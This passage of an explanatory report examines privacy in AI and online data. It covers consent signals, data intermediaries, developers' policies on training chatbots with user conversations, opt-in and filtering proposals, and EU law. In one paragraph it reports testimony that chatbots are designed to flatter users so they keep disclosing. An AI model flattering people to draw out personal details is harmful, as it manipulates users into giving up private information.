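A browser signal could help King's program more in Europe, where websites already need consent for most cookies. The signal would answer consent banners on a person's behalf, reducing consent fatigue while keeping the opt-in default.

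On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed making machine-readable privacy signals legally enforceable through a new Article 88b of the GDPR, part of a package of changes to EU technology law called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the article from its negotiating position on June 18, 2026. As of August, the article's survival depended on the European Parliament.

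Even if Parliament restores it, GPC may not be the right signal. PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first* describes a study in which Sebastian Zimmeck, one of GPC's founders, and five co-authors found that GPC could reduce the number of banners but not eliminate them. American terms such as "sell" and "share" have no settled meaning under the GDPR, and the ePrivacy Directive requires consent to store most cookies even if no one sells the data. Europe could write a similar header for its own laws, but browsers and websites would then have to support two signals.

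### Who could negotiate for you

GPC only lets people refuse data sales. As a next step, King and Meinhardt propose data intermediaries, organizations that would manage a person's data preferences and negotiate with companies for her. She might allow a university to use her health records for research but refuse an advertiser, and the intermediary's software would apply those choices without asking her each time. An intermediary could be a cooperative, a trust, a public body or a private company.

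A cooperative's main advantage would be bargaining power, since a company would find a million members harder to ignore than one customer who dislikes its terms. King and Meinhardt distinguish cooperatives from startups that pay people for their data. They prefer licenses that leave control with the individual, because a sale may bring a small payment and a permanent loss of control.

Most existing intermediaries serve businesses. Consumer Reports offers a limited one for consumers, an app called Permission Slip that sends companies deletion and do-not-sell requests on a user's behalf. A more ambitious service would need common technical standards. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has spent years developing one for personal data "pods" through his company Inrupt. King and Meinhardt acknowledge the difficulty. The GDPR gave Europeans a right to move their data between services,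 but moving a social media history to a competitor is still largely impossible.

California now runs a simpler version of these intermediaries, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Since January 1, 2026, it has let residents ask hundreds of data brokers to delete their information with a single request. Brokers had to begin using the system by August 1. DROP helps residents who don't know which brokers hold their data, which neither GPC nor the ordinary right to opt out can do. But it acts only after brokers have collected the data, and it sends one fixed instruction, so it cannot negotiate terms or give permission for a use that a resident supports.

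An intermediary could become another data broker, a danger King and Meinhardt raise themselves. It may need detailed knowledge of its members to negotiate well, and keeping that knowledge in one place would attract hackers and buyers. If it earned a share of each license, it would make more money whenever its members agreed to more uses. King and Meinhardt want regulators to oversee intermediaries and the law to impose a fiduciary duty on them, requiring them to put their members' interests first. They think an intermediary could meet this duty more easily than a technology platform, whose profits depend on using its customers' data.

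That is plausible for a nonprofit funded by membership fees, but less so for a company paid by data buyers. The safest intermediary would pass on instructions and hold as little data as possible, as DROP and Permission Slip largely do. King and Meinhardt hope intermediaries will do more, and one that licenses data will need strict rules about who pays it.

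## Chatbot conversations as training data

Someone asking a chatbot for advice may mention personal details, such as where she spends her evenings, that a grocery app would have to track her to learn. Chat data includes what users type or upload and the chatbot's replies. Developers collect this data directly, so neither Apple's tracking prompt nor Global Privacy Control stops them from training models on it. Since 2025, King has argued that developers should need users' agreement first.

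### What six developers disclose

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers that by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They started from each company's main policy, mostly as it stood in May 2025, and followed its links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect what a new user would see. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the CCPA, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

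They concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. Their coding of three practices was as follows:

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
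| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that Amazon may review and retain conversations to improve its services, "including AI models". For Google, the table conflicts with the study's main text, which lists Google and Meta as companies that offer no clear way to opt out. According to the text, all six companies keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, so the "No" entries in the table's last column seem to describe only ordinary chats.

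A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. Developers often write that they "may" train on chats, and the researchers treat this as training unless the company rules it out. Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in, Microsoft doesn't train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic doesn't accept minors. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI admit users from age 13 without saying whether they train on those users' chats, and the researchers infer from this silence that they probably do.

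Business customers usually get the opposite default, and their chats stay out of training unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system that gives paying customers privacy, but Anthropic's consumer rules also cover its paid Pro and Max plans. Companies that buy chatbots for their staff can bargain over terms in a way that individual subscribers can't. That difference fits King's broader argument about unequal power better than a divide between free and paid accounts would.

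The defaults were much the same in late 2026. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French guide from September, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as using conversations by default. Meta's rules vary by country, and people in the EU can object. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March, confirms that ChatGPT is trained on people's conversations unless they opt out. The 2025 notice is still the best evidence for Amazon.

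Opting out may have become easier. King and Saade wrote in April 2026 that at least two major chatbots offered no way to opt out. By September, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) gave opt-out advice for users of Meta AI and all the chatbots on Begeek's list.

### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic was the exception until September 2025, with a policy of training Claude on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. It announced the change on August 28 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users had until October 8 to decide whether to allow training on their chats, and after that they could not keep using Claude without choosing. Anthropic would keep their new and resumed chats for five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they refused.

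Anthropic presented the change to Claude.ai's consent model for personal data as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues do the same in their main text, but one of their footnotes reverses the direction.

Anthropic's new arrangement has features of both opt-in and opt-out. It asks users directly, as Apple's prompt does, instead of leaving the choice in a settings menu. But according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*, the training option is already on when a new user signs up, so someone who clicks through the screen without changing the setting has agreed. Under the GDPR's preamble, a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. By that standard the arrangement is an opt-out, though a more visible one than most.

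Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* explains that turning the setting off keeps a user's chats out of future training runs, but not out of runs that have already started or models that already exist. This is a good reason to ask for consent before training, because a developer can't easily remove one person's conversations from a finished model, whereas an advertiser can stop using a profile when someone objects.

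### Why King singles out chats

People tell chatbots things they would not put in a search box. King and colleagues give the example of someone with HIV. A database entry might record the diagnosis, but a conversation about it might also reveal that the person caught the virus by injecting drugs. King told a House subcommittee on November 18, 2025, that people disclose this much partly because developers design chatbots to imitate human conversation and flatter users, which keeps them talking (*Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, King, 2025). The federal law that protects medical records at a doctor's office does not cover what a patient tells a general-purpose chatbot.

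Models can also memorize training data and repeat it word for word. King and Saade point out that this may be more likely with unusual data and with data used late in training. Fine-tuning, when developers adapt a model to a particular use, comes last. A detailed account of a rare illness would be at risk for both reasons if a developer used it in fine-tuning. The risk to chat data is still an inference. King told the subcommittee that researchers had so far demonstrated memorization with text scraped from the internet.

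Her third reason is that most people never change a default, as the iPhone tracking figures also suggest. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues call this guilt-shaming, because switching it off seems to let other people down. That is a harsh reading of a mild phrase, but the label does leave out the risks to the user, and an opt-in request with the same wording would too.

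King also worries about chats being used for advertising. She told Congress that developers would look for ways to make money this way, even though OpenAI and Anthropic were then pledging not to profile consumers. According to King and Saade, by March 2026 OpenAI was testing ads that draw on the content of a conversation, and Meta was using chatbot data to target ads on its social networks. Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads, according to its July 2026 *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. An opt-in rule for training would not cover these uses, so the law would have to address advertising separately.

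### Filtering after consent

King and colleagues recommend that the law require opt-in for model training. They also want developers to filter personal information out of chats and uploaded files by default. In her testimony, King went further, saying that developers should by default remove entire chats on sensitive subjects such as health. In her brief with Saade, she explicitly applies filtering to people who have opted in and asks developers to keep offering temporary chats, which they neither retain nor train on.

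Filtering makes the proposal rely less on consent. A user who agrees to training in January can't foresee what she will tell a chatbot in June, and a filter protects her even if she has forgotten about the setting. Filtering works best on details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers and Social Security numbers. But a story about the only female judge in a small town identifies her without a name, and King and colleagues doubt that developers can ever fully anonymize chats.

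The study found that only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data from chats before training. King repeated this to Congress, but by then it was slightly out of date, because Anthropic had written in its August notice that it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. Neither statement includes a measure of how much personal data still gets through. A legal duty to filter would need such a measure, because otherwise companies could comply just by saying on a help page that they filter.

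### Would opt-in slow AI?

Developers want chats because they need new data. According to King and Saade, developers may already have used up most of the English text on the public web. Anthropic said users' chats would improve its models' coding, analysis and reasoning. If most people ignore an opt-in request, developers lose most of those chats.

Besides TinyStories, King and Meinhardt support their case for smaller, well-chosen datasets with Koala, a chatbot from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators trained it on a small curated dataset and reported results competitive with ChatGPT's at the time. But they built Koala on a Meta model that had already learned from a far larger collection, so it shows only that the final stage of training can use little data. The argument is also hard to apply to chats, because a real person's question, followed by her complaint that the answer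 was wrong, may be exactly the high-quality data they recommend.

Anthropic's history is better evidence. It operated under an opt-in rule until September 2025, and the rule had not kept it from reaching the industry's frontier, where King and colleagues already placed it. But Anthropic then dropped the rule, presumably because it wanted the extra data while its rivals were collecting theirs by default. A law that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones. King and Meinhardt acknowledge that it is hard to compete with free, unregulated data from other jurisdictions.

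The pool of users who opt in could still be very large. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, according to the study. If only one in twenty agreed to training, OpenAI could learn from 35 million people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has quantified the improvement to its models when explaining why it wants chats, so nobody outside the companies can say how much chats from the other 95% would add.

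One weakness in King and Meinhardt's claim that slower progress may be a benefit is that opt-in could also slow some safety work, since Anthropic wants chats partly to improve its detection of scams and abuse. The effect may be modest because, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safety models, whether or not the user agreed to general training. A law could keep a narrow exception of this kind.

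### Who would volunteer?

People who agree to share their chats may be younger, more enthusiastic about technology or less worried about the police than those who refuse. A model trained only on their chats could serve everyone else less well. Microsoft makes a version of this argument in a passage that King and colleagues quote, saying that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. King and colleagues object that Microsoft presents this as a benefit to everybody and leaves out the risks. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about diversity.

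Today's chats are already an unrepresentative sample, because they exclude most business users and everyone who has opted out, and heavy users contribute far more than occasional ones. With opt-in data, developers can correct for some gaps by giving more weight to groups that rarely volunteer. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand speaks a certain language and one in twenty of those opts in, OpenAI still has 35,000 volunteers who speak it. Weighting works less well if the people who refuse differ from the volunteers in ways that the developer can't observe.

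King's filtering rule creates a harder problem, because if developers remove every chat about health, they can't restore the subject by weighting the chats that remain. People will still ask chatbots about their symptoms, so developers would need another source, such as patients who agree to take part in a study or doctors who write sample conversations. King and Meinhardt call for public and private investment in ethically sourced datasets, which could pay for this. These sources would cost more than the chats developers already have.

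### People who never used the chatbot

A user who asks how to help a friend through a divorce also reveals private details about the friend, who has no setting to keep those details out of the training data. Of King's proposals, filtering does the most for people whom others mention, because it can remove the friend's name even when the user has agreed to training.

Opt-in consent does less for people whose data developers scraped from the web. King and Saade describe MegaFace, a University of Washington database of more than four million facial images for training facial recognition systems. Its creators drew partly on old photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2019 *New York Times* reporters traced some of the images to the people who had posted them, many of them parents, and none had known that their children's faces were in the database. An opt-in box in a chatbot could not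 have reached those families, and California law would not help much, since the CCPA excludes most publicly available information.

For scraped data, King and Saade want regulators to make developers remove specific kinds of personal data, even where privacy statutes don't cover it, and disclose the sources of all their training data. California already has a disclosure law, AB 2013, but King and Saade say it lacks specific enforcement provisions and has led to short, vague reports. They also want people to be able to request deletion, but concede that the only certain way to remove something from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive. A developer can instead block a model from giving out a particular phone number, but must keep the number to do so.

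These measures would reduce the harm, but they would not give the Flickr families the chance to refuse in advance, which King wants for chatbot users. Her case for opt-in is much stronger for chats than for scraped data, because a chatbot developer already has an account holder to ask, whereas asking everyone who appears on a public web page would be impractical.

### Legitimate interest in Europe

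An American opt-in rule may look excessive if the GDPR, often treated as the strict model, lets developers train without consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion that accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for developing AI models. A developer must still identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. That last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and on safeguards such as an unconditional opt-out. King and Saade add that it remains unclear how developers must keep a model anonymous when its training data contains personal information.

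King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that referred to the GDPR relied on legitimate interest. They argue that needing data for a business plan does not in itself justify collecting it. European regulators have acted against Clearview AI, which collected facial data without consent, because people's rights outweighed the company's interest. Clearview is an extreme case, since its product identifies strangers from their faces. British guidance that King and Meinhardt cite is more relevant to chatbots. It suggests using legitimate interest where the effect on privacy is limited and people are unlikely to object. Those conditions could fit a request for a pasta recipe, but hardly a conversation about a failing marriage. The GDPR requires a further justification, such as explicit consent, for health data and other sensitive categories.

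EU law may soon give developers a clearer legal basis for training AI on personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that national governments had agreed their position on the data provisions of the Digital Omnibus. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new GDPR article would expressly allow developers to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they build and run AI systems. Many already rely on that basis, but its use for training has been legally contested. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* that the change creates massive loopholes.

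The Council would, however, keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, rejecting a loosening that King and Saade had been watching, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in the European Parliament still far apart in early October, and KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, before the final negotiations. If the proposed article remains after those negotiations, an American law that required opt-in for chats would be stricter than Europe's.
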